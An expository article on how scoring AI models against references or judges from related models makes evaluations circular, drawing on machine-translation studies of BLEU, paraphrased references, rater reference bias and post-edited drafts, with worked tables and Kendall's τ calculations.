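# Scoring the alignment of AI models against references written by another model: where the circularity comes from and how to remove it

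## References, metrics and judges, and how a score becomes circular

An alignment evaluation tests whether an AI model behaves as people want it to, which includes helping with what they ask, telling the truth, and giving advice that fits human values. The models here are large language models, which produce text in response to a prompt. Most of their answers have no single correct wording, so evaluators often compare them with a reference, a text they treat as a good answer. Another model that is already considered well aligned is an easy source of references. A score against such a reference can measure both how good the answer is and how closely it resembles the reference writer's style and values. Researchers in machine translation have studied this problem longest, using references written by human translators.

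*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines an artificial agent A as aligned with a human H when A "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Nobody can measure what H wants directly, so every evaluation measures something more tractable instead. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (Azmat, Abbas and colleagues at IBM Research, 2025) tested whether models could recognise harmful text, how good their corrected answers were, how much time and memory the correction took, and how often unsafe prompts got through. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) took 115,000 pairs of prompts from Wikipedia's sections on controversies, each pair framing opposite sides of one public debate, and had a model score whether the answers held to the same view.

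The simplest design is a single question, as in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which asks a model to rate from 0 to 100 how well an answer aligns with human values. The model can also give one of two other replies, one for refusals and one for stray computer code. The prompt includes no reference and doesn't define human values, so the scoring model has to rely on its training for a definition.

### Four roles and three uses

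A model can play four roles in an evaluation. The *candidate* is the model under test. The *reference writer* produces the text that counts as a good answer. The *judge* is a model prompted to grade answers or choose between two. The *teacher* is a model whose output went into the candidate's training data, so the candidate picked up some of its habits.

One model often fills several of these roles because evaluators use whichever strong model is available. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a paper on grading machine-written reports, warns that scores may be inflated when one model both generates a text and grades it. Two teams can create this overlap unintentionally by using the same underlying model or similar prompts.

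Evaluations use a model's text as a standard of comparison in three ways. It can be the gold text for a metric, a formula or trained scorer that computes how similar the candidate's answer is to it. It can be an answer key in a judge's prompt, as in parts of MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions. Or it can be the baseline in a pairwise ranking, as in AlpacaEval, which reports how often a judge picks the candidate's answer over a fixed baseline model's answer.

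Resembling the reference writer affects a candidate's score differently under a metric, an answer key and a pairwise ranking. A metric rewards resemblance directly because it computes only similarity. With an answer key, the effect depends on how literally the judge applies the key. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), the judge's own answer fills the reference slot in the prompt template, so the judge and the reference writer are the same model. In a pairwise ranking, an answer identical to the opponent's earns only a tie, but a judge that favours the opponent's kind of text puts every candidate that writes differently at a disadvantage.

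Judges became popular because the alternatives were poor. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes expert assessment as costly and hard to scale, and overlap metrics as weak on tasks such as story generation. A judge prompt can be a simple request to pick the better of two summaries. But judges are not fully consistent. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then not favour the first when comparing them side by side.

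In Li and colleagues' formal definition, the reference is an optional input, and an evaluation that omits it is called reference-free. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) argues that omitting it is not an easy way to escape the kind of influence a reference writer has, because a reference-free metric amounts to one text generator grading others. The metric computes a number from an input and an output, as a generator does internally when it decides which output to produce. If the metric were used as a generator, the output it selected would by definition be the one it scores highest.

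Their example is a German sentence about a man who is not ill but has a mighty *Kater*, a word that means both "tomcat" and "hangover". Prism-src, a metric built on a translation model, gave the human translation, which used the "hangover" meaning, a score of −1.6. It gave a better score, −0.4, to a translation in which the man "has only one powerful cat". Without a reference, then, the score depends on how closely a translation resembles what the scoring model would write, rather than what a reference writer wrote.

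### What the metrics compute

BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) comes from machine translation and counts shared n-grams, an n-gram being a run of n consecutive words. For each n up to some limit N, usually 4, it takes the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. This share is the precision pₙ. Each n-gram in the reference can match only once, so repeating a good word gains nothing. BLEU then combines the precisions and multiplies by a brevity penalty, BP:

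BLEU = BP × exp( Σₙ wₙ log pₙ )

BP = 1 if h > r, and BP = exp(1 − r/h) if h ≤ r

Here h is the candidate's length in words, r is the reference's length, and the weights wₙ are normally all 1/N, which makes the second factor a geometric mean. Without the penalty, a two-word answer could score perfectly if both words appeared together in the reference.

ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, instead measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that also appear in the candidate. A variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

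Suppose a user asks what to do about a colleague who falsifies safety records, and the reference is "You should report this to your manager". The table gives the scores of three candidates against this reference, with BLEU limited to single words and word pairs (N = 2).

| Candidate | Words matched | Word pairs matched | BLEU | ROUGE recall, single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You should report this to your supervisor | 6 of 7 | 5 of 6 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
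| Tell your manager about it | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| You should not report this to your manager | 7 of 8 | 5 of 7 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

The first two candidates give the same advice, but one scores four times as high as the other. The third gives the opposite advice, yet its BLEU score is nearly as high as the best candidate's and its ROUGE score is perfect. At the standard N = 4, the second candidate's BLEU score would be zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference.

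If a different writer supplies the reference and happens to word it as "Tell your manager about it", the second candidate scores a perfect 1. The first shares only the word "your" with the new reference and falls to 0. The ranking has flipped, although both pieces of advice are as good as before.

Metrics that compare meanings soften this. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give the reference "people like foreign cars", for which BLEU puts "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". Their metric uses a language model called BERT to turn each word or word piece into a vector that depends on its context. It then pairs each one with its most similar counterpart in the other text. Recall is the average similarity over the reference's k pieces:

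R = (1/k) Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · x̂ⱼ)

where xᵢ and x̂ⱼ are the vectors, scaled to length 1, for the reference and the candidate. Precision is the same average over the candidate's pieces, and the usual reported score is the harmonic mean of the two. Across 363 translation and image-captioning systems, BERTScore tracked human judgements better than the older metrics did. It still measures closeness to one particular text, though. An answer that recommended the company's ethics hotline might be just as sound as the reference and would still lose points.

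Word overlap with good model-written references carries a good deal of information about the quality of open-ended answers. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, and had nine models write references. With five references per prompt, BLEU picked the answer the user preferred 74.2% of the time. Always picking the longer answer was right 65.1% of the time, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained specifically to predict human preferences was right 76.7% of the time.

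The result depended on which model wrote the references. Single references from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave over 72% agreement, while those from the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B gave 60.9%, worse than going by length. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model, gave only 69.5%. Chang and colleagues attribute this to verbosity, since Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. So the reference writer's style affected how well the metric worked. These figures are averages over all the answers, so they don't show whether models related to Claude get inflated scores when Claude writes the references.

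### Comparing a scorer with people

Researchers often use three statistics to check a metric or a judge against human ratings. Spearman's ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores after each set is converted to ranks (first, second, third and so on). Kendall's τ is the share of system pairs that the two rankings order alike minus the share that they order oppositely. Both run from −1, for reversed rankings, to 1, for identical ones.

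Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree, beyond chance, when they sort items into categories. It equals (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If two raters agree on 70% of items and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.4.

A scorer's ranking of systems can correlate highly with the human ranking even when the two often disagree about individual answers. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) cites work on conversational systems in which the ranking of systems matched the human ranking perfectly (ρ = 1) while agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61. *DoGMaTiQ* notes that including weak systems also raises the correlation. A scorer can easily tell them from good systems, even if it gets the order wrong at the top of the ranking, which is the part most people read.

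### The decomposition

Dietz and colleagues illustrate circularity with BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by keywords. If evaluators defined the relevant documents as the ten that BM25 ranks highest, BM25 would get a perfect score, and no one would accept the test. The circularity is harder to see with language models, because the reference writer and the candidate are usually different models with something in common.

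A simple decomposition makes the loop explicit. For a candidate c and a reference writer w:

score(c, w) = quality(c) + bias(c, w) + noise

Quality is how good the candidate's answers are, whoever wrote the references. Noise covers the accidents of which prompts came up and which answers the candidate happened to produce, and it shrinks as the number of prompts grows. The bias term belongs to the pair, and more prompts do nothing to reduce it. For two candidates a and b under the same writer, the gap in scores is:

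score(a, w) − score(b, w) = [quality(a) − quality(b)] + [bias(a, w) − bias(b, w)] + noise

Any bias that affects both candidates equally cancels. The evaluation is circular when the bias term grows with the kinship between c and w, which may be versions of one model, teacher and student, or models trained on much of the same data. Kinship is greatest when c = w, meaning the candidate wrote the references itself. The same equation holds when a judge takes the place of w.

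An experiment by Dietz and colleagues shows that using a judge to build a system can improve the system and also inflate the score it gets from that judge. They took the search systems that research teams had entered in a 2024 track of TREC, a long-running evaluation campaign, and re-sorted each system's results with Umbrela, a model-based judge of relevance. The re-sorting improved the results according to human assessors. But when Umbrela was also used for scoring, twelve of the re-sorted systems got above 0.95 on a 0-to-1 measure of ranking quality, while human labels put them between 0.68 and 0.72.

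Some of that gap may come from equal leniency towards every system, which would cancel out when systems are compared. The order of the systems is better evidence. Umbrela's ranking differed from the humans' in 18% of system pairs, more than twice the rate for the original systems. If there are no ties, 18% corresponds to a Kendall's τ of 0.64.

An incorrect reference is a different fault from a circular one. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026), whose references come from GPT-5 Mini, argues that errors in the references affect all models equally and so do not change the ranking. That is roughly right if no candidate shares the errors, though strong candidates still lose more points because they would have answered more of the affected questions correctly. The argument fails when a model related to the reference writer makes the same mistake and gets credit for it,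 because the incorrect reference is then also circular.

The benchmark's other defence is better. Its reference writer, seven candidates and three judges reportedly come from separate training pipelines. It also checks for bad references by looking for questions on which the strongest models scored low. This check can catch an error that only GPT-5 Mini makes, but it will miss one that the strongest models share.

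A model related to the reference writer can still deserve a high score. Two answers may share wording because both are correct. In one example from Chang and colleagues, the prompt asks for the world's population in 2000, and the answer with the right figure, 6.1 billion, overlaps more with the reference than the answer with a wrong one. That overlap reflects quality. The related model may also just be the best one in the test. With a single reference writer, we can't tell from the scores alone whether a model scored high because its answers are better or because it is related to the writer. That takes outside information, such as references from an unrelated writer or ratings from people.

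The bias can also penalize a candidate for being better than the reference writer. Ian Soboroff, an information-retrieval researcher whom Dietz and colleagues quote, warns that a model which writes the truth data becomes "a ceiling on performance". A candidate that departs from a mediocre reference to give a better answer loses points, and it loses the most on the questions where it has improved most.

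## Style bias in human translation references and the paraphrasing remedy

In machine translation, a person usually writes the references, so no candidate is a version of the writer. Human references still favour some candidates, because translators as a group have a style that some systems match more closely than others.

Linguists call this style translationese. Translators tend to simplify and to keep the word order, sentence structure and vocabulary that the source language suggests. The result is usually correct but reads less naturally than text originally written in the language. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) gives the example of the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle". The standard German translation keeps the English order, with the bells before the churches. A German paraphrase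 reverses the order and means roughly "The problems in Harlem's churches are silencing the bells of St. Martin's".

They also measured how closely the word order of whole translations follows the source. A program matched English words with their German counterparts, and the researchers averaged the distance between their positions. The average was 5.17 for the standard translation and 5.27 for a second one by other translators. For paraphrases of the two, it was 6.43 and 6.88, respectively.

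Under BLEU, this habit gives literal systems a scoring advantage. A translator and a literal system both follow the English word order, so they independently produce many of the same word sequences. A system that rewrites the sentence in more natural German matches fewer of those sequences and scores lower, even if readers would prefer its version. In the notation of the previous section, bias(c, w) is larger for a literal candidate c, whichever translator w wrote the reference. Hiring a second translator changes little, because that translator has the same habits.

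### The English–German experiment

Freitag and colleagues tested whether scoring against references in a different style would rank systems more accurately. They used the 22 systems that teams had entered for English–German news translation in the 2019 competition of WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. People had already rated these systems by comparing their output with the English source (Toral, 2020, *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*), so the human ranking didn't depend on any of the references under test.

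The 1,997 test sentences came with one German reference. The researchers commissioned a second from ten professional linguists, who were not allowed to use dictionaries or machine translation, or to copy text from the source. Different linguists at the same translation service then paraphrased both references. In a pilot on 100 sentences, the linguists had made only small changes and the scores had barely moved, so the researchers rewrote the instructions to ask them to paraphrase "as much as possible". The linguists had to read the sentence several times, note the key concepts, write their own version without looking at the original, and rework any phrases that were still too similar. The instructions also suggested starting at a different point in the sentence, using synonyms and changing the structure.

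The clearest result comes from three extra systems that the researchers chose because they differ in style. The first learned only from bitext, meaning sentences paired with their translations. The second adds a model that post-edits the output to make it more natural. The third uses back-translation, in which developers machine-translate text originally written in German into English and train the system to produce the German from the English. Its training data therefore includes a lot of German that isn't translationese.

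| | Bitext only | With post-editing model | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating (0–100) | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, standard reference | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, paraphrase of that reference | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

With the standard reference, the system that people liked least gets the highest BLEU score. Adding the post-editing model lowers BLEU by nearly five points, although people thought it improved the translations. With the paraphrased reference, BLEU ranks all three systems in the same order as people did.

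The paraphrase scores are low because a heavily reworded sentence shares few four-word runs with anything, and the systems are only 0.2 points apart. Results from three systems with such thin margins wouldn't be conclusive on their own. But the standard reference's error is large, and a more accurate translation doesn't correct it. When the researchers built a composite reference by choosing, for each sentence, whichever of the two human translations raters had scored higher, the systems scored 35.0, 32.1 and 34.9, which is the same wrong order.

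Developers choose between techniques largely by BLEU, so a bias like this may have led them to drop methods that worked. Freitag and colleagues raised this possibility and released all their references so that others could recheck old decisions.

### Kendall's τ, worked by hand

The 22 competition entries give a broader test. The table shows the seven that people rated highest, best first. The human scores are standardised, so 0 is about average.

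| System | Human score | BLEU, standard reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.347 | 43.6 | 15.1 |
| Microsoft (sd) | 0.311 | 44.8 | 14.9 |
| Microsoft (dl) | 0.296 | 44.8 | 14.9 |
| MSRA | 0.214 | 46.0 | 14.2 |
| UCAM | 0.213 | 44.1 | 14.2 |
| NEU | 0.208 | 44.6 | 14.0 |
| MLLP | 0.189 | 42.4 | 13.3 |

Seven systems make 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs. A pair is concordant if the system that people rated higher also has the higher BLEU score, and discordant if it has the lower one.

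Take the standard reference first. Facebook's system, the best according to people, outscores only MLLP, which gives 1 concordant pair and 5 discordant ones. The two Microsoft systems tie with each other. Each scores above UCAM, NEU and MLLP but below MSRA, which adds 6 concordant pairs and 2 discordant. MSRA scores above all three systems below it (3 concordant). UCAM scores below NEU and above MLLP (1 of each), and NEU scores above MLLP (1 concordant). The total is 12 concordant, 8 discordant and 1 tie:

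τ = (12 − 8) / 21 ≈ 0.19

With the paraphrased reference, no pair is in the wrong order. The two Microsoft systems tie, MSRA ties with UCAM, and the other 19 pairs are concordant:

τ = (19 − 0) / 21 ≈ 0.90

The software that Freitag and colleagues used corrects for ties, which would make these values about 0.20 and 0.95.

Over all 22 systems, paraphrasing the standard reference raises τ only from 0.72 to 0.79, but this small gain mostly reflects a large improvement among the top seven systems. The 22 systems make 231 pairs, and only 21 of those are between top-seven systems. Most of the others are easy comparisons between a good system and a weak one, which inflate the correlation, as discussed in the previous section. Among the top seven, paraphrasing raises concordant minus discordant pairs from 4 to 19. Dividing that gain of 15 by all 231 pairs gives 0.065, which is nearly the whole 0.07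 increase in τ.

Some of the agreement at the top may be luck, because people scored MSRA, UCAM and NEU within 0.006 of each other and their true order is uncertain. Their order doesn't affect the worst error, which is that scoring against the standard reference ranks the clear winner sixth out of seven.

The standard reference also has flaws besides translationese. The composite of the better-rated human translations, which failed on the three extra systems, does fairly well here, with 18 concordant pairs, 2 discordant and 1 tie (τ ≈ 0.76). This is probably because the top entries were built in similar ways and differ little in style, so a more accurate reference is enough to rank most of them correctly. The style of the reference matters most when the systems' translations differ in style.

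BLEU's correlation with human ratings also breaks down among the best systems in other languages. *Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing* (Thompson and Post, 2020) looked at the four best systems in each of 18 translation directions at WMT 2019. BLEU correlated negatively with human ratings in five of the 18 directions. A correlation over four systems is unstable, so the individual values mean little.

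### Why the most accurate references were not the most useful

Raters scored every reference for how well it conveyed the English. These scores were a poor predictor of how well the reference ranked systems, so a better translation did not reliably make a better reference.

| Reference | Rating of the reference (0–100) | τ over 22 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Standard translation | 85.3 | 0.72 |
| Second translation | 86.7 | 0.76 |
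| Paraphrase of the standard translation | 81.8 | 0.79 |
| Paraphrase of the second translation | 80.8 | 0.77 |
| Better-rated translation for each sentence | 92.8 | 0.78 |
| Better-rated paraphrase for each sentence | 89.1 | 0.78 |
| Best-rated of all four for each sentence | 95.3 | 0.79 |

Reversing one pair of systems changes τ by 2/231, or about 0.009, so the last five rows differ by only one or two pairs. Still, a paraphrase rated 81.8 did as well as a composite rated 95.3. The rating measures whether the reference has the right meaning. How well the reference ranks systems depends on which wordings score well against it, and these can be mainly literal ones even when the reference is perfectly accurate.

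Freitag and colleagues suspect that the ratings are also somewhat unfair to the paraphrases, because a translation is easier to check when it follows the source word by word. If they are right, human ratings of systems also favor word-by-word translations, and people in the three-system test would have underrated the two more natural systems even though they preferred them.

The standard reference and the paraphrase match different n-grams. For Facebook's winning entry, the four-token run that most often matched the standard reference was ", sagte er ." (", he said."), with 28 matches, counting punctuation marks as tokens. Another common match was the German for "added that". Any system that keeps the English sentence structure will produce these phrases, whether or not it translates the rest well. Against the paraphrase, the most frequent matches were "Wheeling, West Virginia", "von Christine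 Blasey Ford" and "Erdbeben der Stärke 7,5" (a magnitude 7.5 earthquake), with three each. Names and figures survive rewording, so these matches depend more on whether the system conveyed the facts.

A sentence can be translated correctly in many ways, so the traditional approach is to score against several references at once, as BLEU's designers intended. In multi-reference BLEU, an n-gram counts as a match if it appears in any of the references. The two ordinary translations together reached a τ of 0.75, slightly below the second translation alone. They share the same style, so pooling them mostly adds more literal wordings. Adding both paraphrases to the pool left τ at 0.75. The few n-grams that match a paraphrase mostly match an ordinary translation already, so the ordinary translations still determine the score. The paraphrase therefore has to replace the original reference to remove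 the bias.

Paraphrasing also helped most other metrics, though less uniformly. YiSi-1, which compares vectors much as BERTScore does, rose from 0.78 to 0.84 when the paraphrase replaced the standard reference. BERTScore rose from 0.78 to 0.82, but it also reached 0.82 with the better-rated ordinary translations. TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, didn't improve. On the 2018 competition, where the linguists paraphrased only the references for sentences originally written in English, BLEU's τ rose from 0.75 to 0.91.

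### Machine paraphrases

A model can paraphrase much more cheaply than a linguist. In *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing*, Bawden, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained models to paraphrase English sentences and added the paraphrases to the WMT 2019 references for translation into English.

The gains were small. Five paraphrases per reference, randomly sampled from a model, raised BLEU's correlation with human ratings by 0.024 on average, while the best metric in that year's competition was 0.079 above BLEU. Ten or twenty paraphrases did no better than five.

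Bawden and colleagues found out why by counting comparisons between a better and a worse translation. Adding machine paraphrases corrected BLEU's ranking in up to 9.6% of comparisons but made a correct ranking wrong in almost as many, since every new reference also contains runs of words that occur in bad translations. Paraphrases that two native speakers wrote for 500 German–English sentences had a similar problem, correcting 8.3% of rankings and making 6.5% wrong.

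Accuracy again mattered less than one might expect. Raters gave the randomly sampled paraphrases 85.0 out of 100 for keeping the reference's meaning, the lowest score of any method they rated, and gave the human paraphrases 95.2. Yet sampling helped BLEU more than the other automatic methods that aimed for variety, probably because its output was the most varied.

These results don't show that machine paraphrases are useless as replacements for the original reference, because Bawden and colleagues always kept the original in the pool. The German experiment suggests that this alone would preserve most of the bias. The human ratings they used as a yardstick may also have favoured the original reference, because WMT's raters for translation into English saw a reference while scoring.

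One of their methods comes close to making the evaluation circular. They looked for n-grams that at least 75% of the better systems produced but the reference lacked, and forced the paraphrasing model to include them. This gave the highest average gain, 0.025. A reference built this way contains the candidates' own wording, so it could reward whatever they have in common, including shared mistakes. To guard against this, the researchers took the n-grams from half of the systems and tested on the other half. On the German–English sample, the forced paraphrases produced an average BLEU score of 56.5, against 48.9 with human paraphrases, but didn't rank the systems any better. Apparently, they raised the scores of bad translations as well as good ones.

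Machine paraphrases are also limited in how far they move from the original. On the 500-sentence sample, the human paraphrases were twice as varied in vocabulary as the sampled machine paraphrases (0.80 against 0.40 on a 0-to-1 scale). A follow-up to the German experiment, *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2020), cites evidence from 2017 to 2019 that machine paraphrases get much worse as they share fewer words with the input. Current language models rewrite sentences far more fluently, so quality is probably no longer the main obstacle, but the paraphrasing model's own style remains a concern.

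Thompson and Post provide some evidence on that. Their metric, Prism, uses a paraphrasing model to score translations instead of writing new references. (The reference-free metric that failed on the German "hangover" sentence in the previous section is a version of it.) The model computes how probable it finds the candidate's sentence as a rewording of the reference. For a sentence y of n tokens (words or pieces of words) and a sentence x that it might paraphrase:

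H(y | x) = (1/n) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Prism averages H(candidate | reference) and H(reference | candidate), so that both missing and added information lower the score.

In one example, the reference is "Jason went to school at the University of Madrid". H(candidate | reference) is −0.57 for the paraphrase "Jason attended the University of Madrid" and −1.06 for a copy of the reference with Berlin in place of Madrid, so it correctly ranks the paraphrase higher. Sentence-level BLEU reverses the ranking, giving the paraphrase 41.1 and the sentence with the wrong city 78.3.

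Thompson and Post argue that a model used this way should give an exact copy of the reference about as high a probability as any other output, since a candidate that matches the reference should get the highest score. They got close to this by training a translation model on 39 languages and having it "translate" within one language, such as from Czech to Czech. An ordinary paraphrasing model instead assigned its own rewording a higher probability than a copy of the input, and it sometimes changed the meaning. Because its training rewarded changing words, it gave nearly the same score to candidates that matched the reference closely and to those that matched only moderately.

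The practical damage was small and usually not statistically significant. Only about 8.5% of the outputs were close enough to the reference for the difference to matter. Thompson and Post expect the damage to grow as systems improve. Still, the experiment shows that a paraphrasing model is biased towards its own wordings over the text it is supposed to paraphrase.

### Raters who see the reference

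If metrics favour candidates that resemble the reference, human raters might too. In many human evaluations, raters see a reference instead of the source so that they need to know only one language.

Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, had 25 people rate the same 100 machine translations from Chinese into English from 1 to 5. Twenty worked from references, in four groups of five that each saw a different professional translation. The other five worked from the Chinese source. One machine translation read "But all this is beyond the control of you". Raters who saw the reference "But all this is beyond your control" gave it 3.4 on average. Those who saw "But you can't choose that" gave it 2.8, and the other two groups gave it 2.0.

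The main evidence was agreement between raters. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.197 for pairs of raters who saw the same reference, 0.163 for pairs who saw different ones, and 0.190 for pairs who rated against the source. The researchers reported that the first two figures differed significantly and concluded that references strongly bias human raters. They recommended rating against the source instead.

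Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, reanalysed the 2016 study's data and disagreed with its conclusion. The 2016 study had estimated its uncertainty with a variant of the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws samples from the data to see how much a result varies. But it redrew too few times, used samples that were too small, drew them without replacement and reported intervals that were too narrow. After corrections, the two intervals overlap. The groups' average ratings also ranged from 1.98 to 2.74, but this may not be an effect of the reference, because individual raters who saw the same reference differed by as much as 0.97 in their averages.

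That removes the 2016 study's proof of the bias, but it doesn't show that the bias is absent. The gap in kappa is still in the predicted direction, and agreement was so low throughout that a study of this size couldn't have determined whether the bias exists.

Ma and colleagues' own experiment is more informative. Crowd workers rated the same 100 translations twice, once against an ordinary reference and once against a translator's correction of the machine output. The corrected version differs from the output only where the output is wrong, so a good translation can't lose points for its wording. If ordinary references biased raters, some translations would score low against the reference and high against their corrected versions, but almost none did. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.885, and at 0.854 for 70 translations from English into Spanish. BLEU correlated with the ratings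 against the corrected versions at only 0.399 and 0.588.

People are evidently much better than BLEU at seeing past differences in wording, but there were two exceptions. One translation scored unfairly low because the reference contained a mistake. *REBEAL* (2026) likewise notes that errors in references can mislead even expert raters. The other translated "A straightforward man" as "Un hombre sencillo" (a simple man), while the reference had "Un hombre sincero" (a sincere man). Ma and colleagues considered both correct, but raters who saw only the reference marked the system's translation down because they had no way to recognise that a different meaning was also acceptable.

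The translations in this dispute were also fairly poor, with average ratings below 3 out of 5. A modest bias hardly changes the ranking of translations that differ a lot in quality, but it matters more when they are close, as with those from the best systems and human translators.

Toral re-examined a WMT 2019 result in which raters compared German–English translations with a reference and Facebook's system came out level with a human translator. The reference, by a different translator, happened to be much closer to the system's output (BLEU 35.9) than to the competing human translation (21.9). Toral had new raters compare the translations with the German source instead. Two professional translators preferred the competing human translation to the system's, by 46% to 34% and by 57% to 35%. They also preferred it to the reference. Toral concludes that reference bias seems to have contributed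 to the claim that the system had matched human quality.

That is plausible, but besides having no reference, the new raters saw more of the surrounding text, and two of the three were professional translators. The third, who wasn't a translator, preferred the system to the competing human translation by 66% to 19% even without a reference. Expertise seems to have mattered at least as much as the reference did.

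By then, some evaluators were already scoring translations against the source text instead of a reference. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) had bilingual raters compare each translation with the Chinese text to avoid reference bias. They cite a 2017 campaign in which raters were stricter when they saw a reference than when they saw the source. This alone doesn't show that references distort rankings, since the raters may have been equally strict with every system.

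Monolingual rating may be a cheaper way to avoid references, since bilingual raters are harder to find. Picinini and Castilho (2025), in *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had four professional translators rate whole documents in Brazilian Portuguese with neither source nor reference. A week later the translators rated the same texts with the English source. The two systems averaged 3.8 and 4.7 out of 5 without the source, and 3.8 and 4.6 with it. The study covered only 124 sentences, and a rater who never sees the source could still miss a wrong figure in a fluent translation.

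Metrics that receive both the source and a reference may give the source little weight. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, took 6,902 good translations and replaced either the source or the reference with an unrelated sentence. For COMET, a widely used trained metric, the wrong source lowered the average score by 0.04 and the wrong reference lowered it by 0.44. Two newer metrics were more balanced, with the wrong reference lowering the score 1.5 and 1.3 times as much as the wrong source.

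### Paraphrasing a reference that a model wrote

Like translators, a model that writes reference answers has habits of wording, and candidates that learned from it or from similar data may share them and score higher as a result. Human paraphrasing should remove much of that advantage, for the same reason it removed the credit for matching ", he said". It doesn't change the content, because the linguists were told to change everything except the meaning.

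Gain and colleagues give an example of bias that paraphrasing leaves in place. In "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", the proposal could be either man's. If the target language forces a choice, the translator might make it Mohan's. Every faithful paraphrase of that translation will keep this choice, so a system that chose Ravi will still lose points for an equally good reading.

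Advice offers far more choices of this kind. In the previous section's example, a colleague falsifies safety records and the reference recommends telling a manager. However thoroughly a linguist rewords that reference, it will still recommend the manager, and if it didn't mention the regulator or protection against retaliation before, it still won't. A candidate that raises them gets no credit, while a candidate related to the reference writer may leave out the same things and lose nothing. Switching to the source helps less here than in translation, because a request for advice doesn't determine the answer in the way a source sentence largely determines its translation.

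The bias term therefore splits in two. If w decides the content of the reference and p rewords it thoroughly:

score(c) = quality(c) + wording bias(c, p) + content bias(c, w) + noise

Without paraphrasing, the writer of a reference chooses both its content and its wording. When linguists paraphrase the references, the wording bias probably differs little between candidates, since no candidate writes much like a person who is trying to be original. When another model paraphrases them, the bias shifts to favor candidates that share that model's style. For instance, if GPT-4o paraphrases Claude's references, candidates that write like Claude lose their advantage in wording and candidates that write like GPT-4o gain one. Both groups are still scored against Claude's choice of what to say.

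## References drafted by a machine

Translators often post-edit, which means they correct a draft produced by a machine translation system. If evaluators then use the corrected text as a reference, much of the reference's wording comes from the machine. Such a reference is the closest parallel in translation to an alignment reference that a model drafted and a person approved.

### How the draft survives editing

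Post-editing is faster than translating from scratch, and many studies have found that it produces no more errors. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, looked for differences that error counts miss. One measure was vocabulary variety, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. In six comparisons, post-edited text scored 1.2% to 4.8% lower than human translation, and raw machine output scored 2.9% to 10.9% lower. Machine translation tends to pick the most common rendering of a word, and post-editors replace only some of these choices.

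Grammar showed much the same pattern. Toral labelled every word with its part of speech, then used two language models to test whether the sequences of labels looked more like the source language or the target language. For German–English news, post-edited text scored 14% lower than human translation on resemblance to the target language, and raw machine output scored 34% lower. The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain because the human translators worked from a Czech original rather than the German.

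In a 2017 study that Toral cites, neither translation students nor a trained classifier could distinguish post-edited text from text translated from scratch. But a metric that counts shared word sequences still counts the wording that post-edited text shares with machine output. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) reports that a model trained to reproduce post-edits also became more likely to produce the faulty machine drafts behind them, which it had never seen.

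### Scoring systems against corrected drafts

*Potential and Limits of Using Post-edits as Reference Translations for MT Evaluation* (Popović, Arčan and Lommel, 2016) measures how much a system's score rises when the reference is a correction of its own draft. It compares two statistical systems, which learned from translated text, and two rule-based ones on news texts in English, German and Spanish. Professional translators had post-edited the output of all four, so the researchers could score every system against every set of corrections. The table gives the BLEU scores.

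| Reference | Statistical 1 | Statistical 2 | Rule-based 1 | Rule-based 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-edit of Statistical 1 | 41.0 | 25.8 | 22.5 | 20.0 |
| Post-edit of Statistical 2 | 27.8 | 35.4 | 21.2 | 19.7 |
| Post-edit of Rule-based 1 | 22.4 | 19.4 | 46.6 | 25.9 |
| Post-edit of Rule-based 2 | 21.7 | 19.4 | 28.8 | 41.3 |
| All four post-edits together | 44.9 | 39.4 | 50.0 | 45.1 |
| Place in the human ranking | 3rd | 4th | 1st | 2nd |

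Each column scores the same translations against different references, so differences within a column come from the reference, not translation quality. Every system scores at least 9 points higher against its own corrected draft than against any other reference. Similarity between systems also affects the scores. When the reference is a statistical system's corrected draft, both statistical systems score above both rule-based ones, although people ranked both rule-based systems higher.

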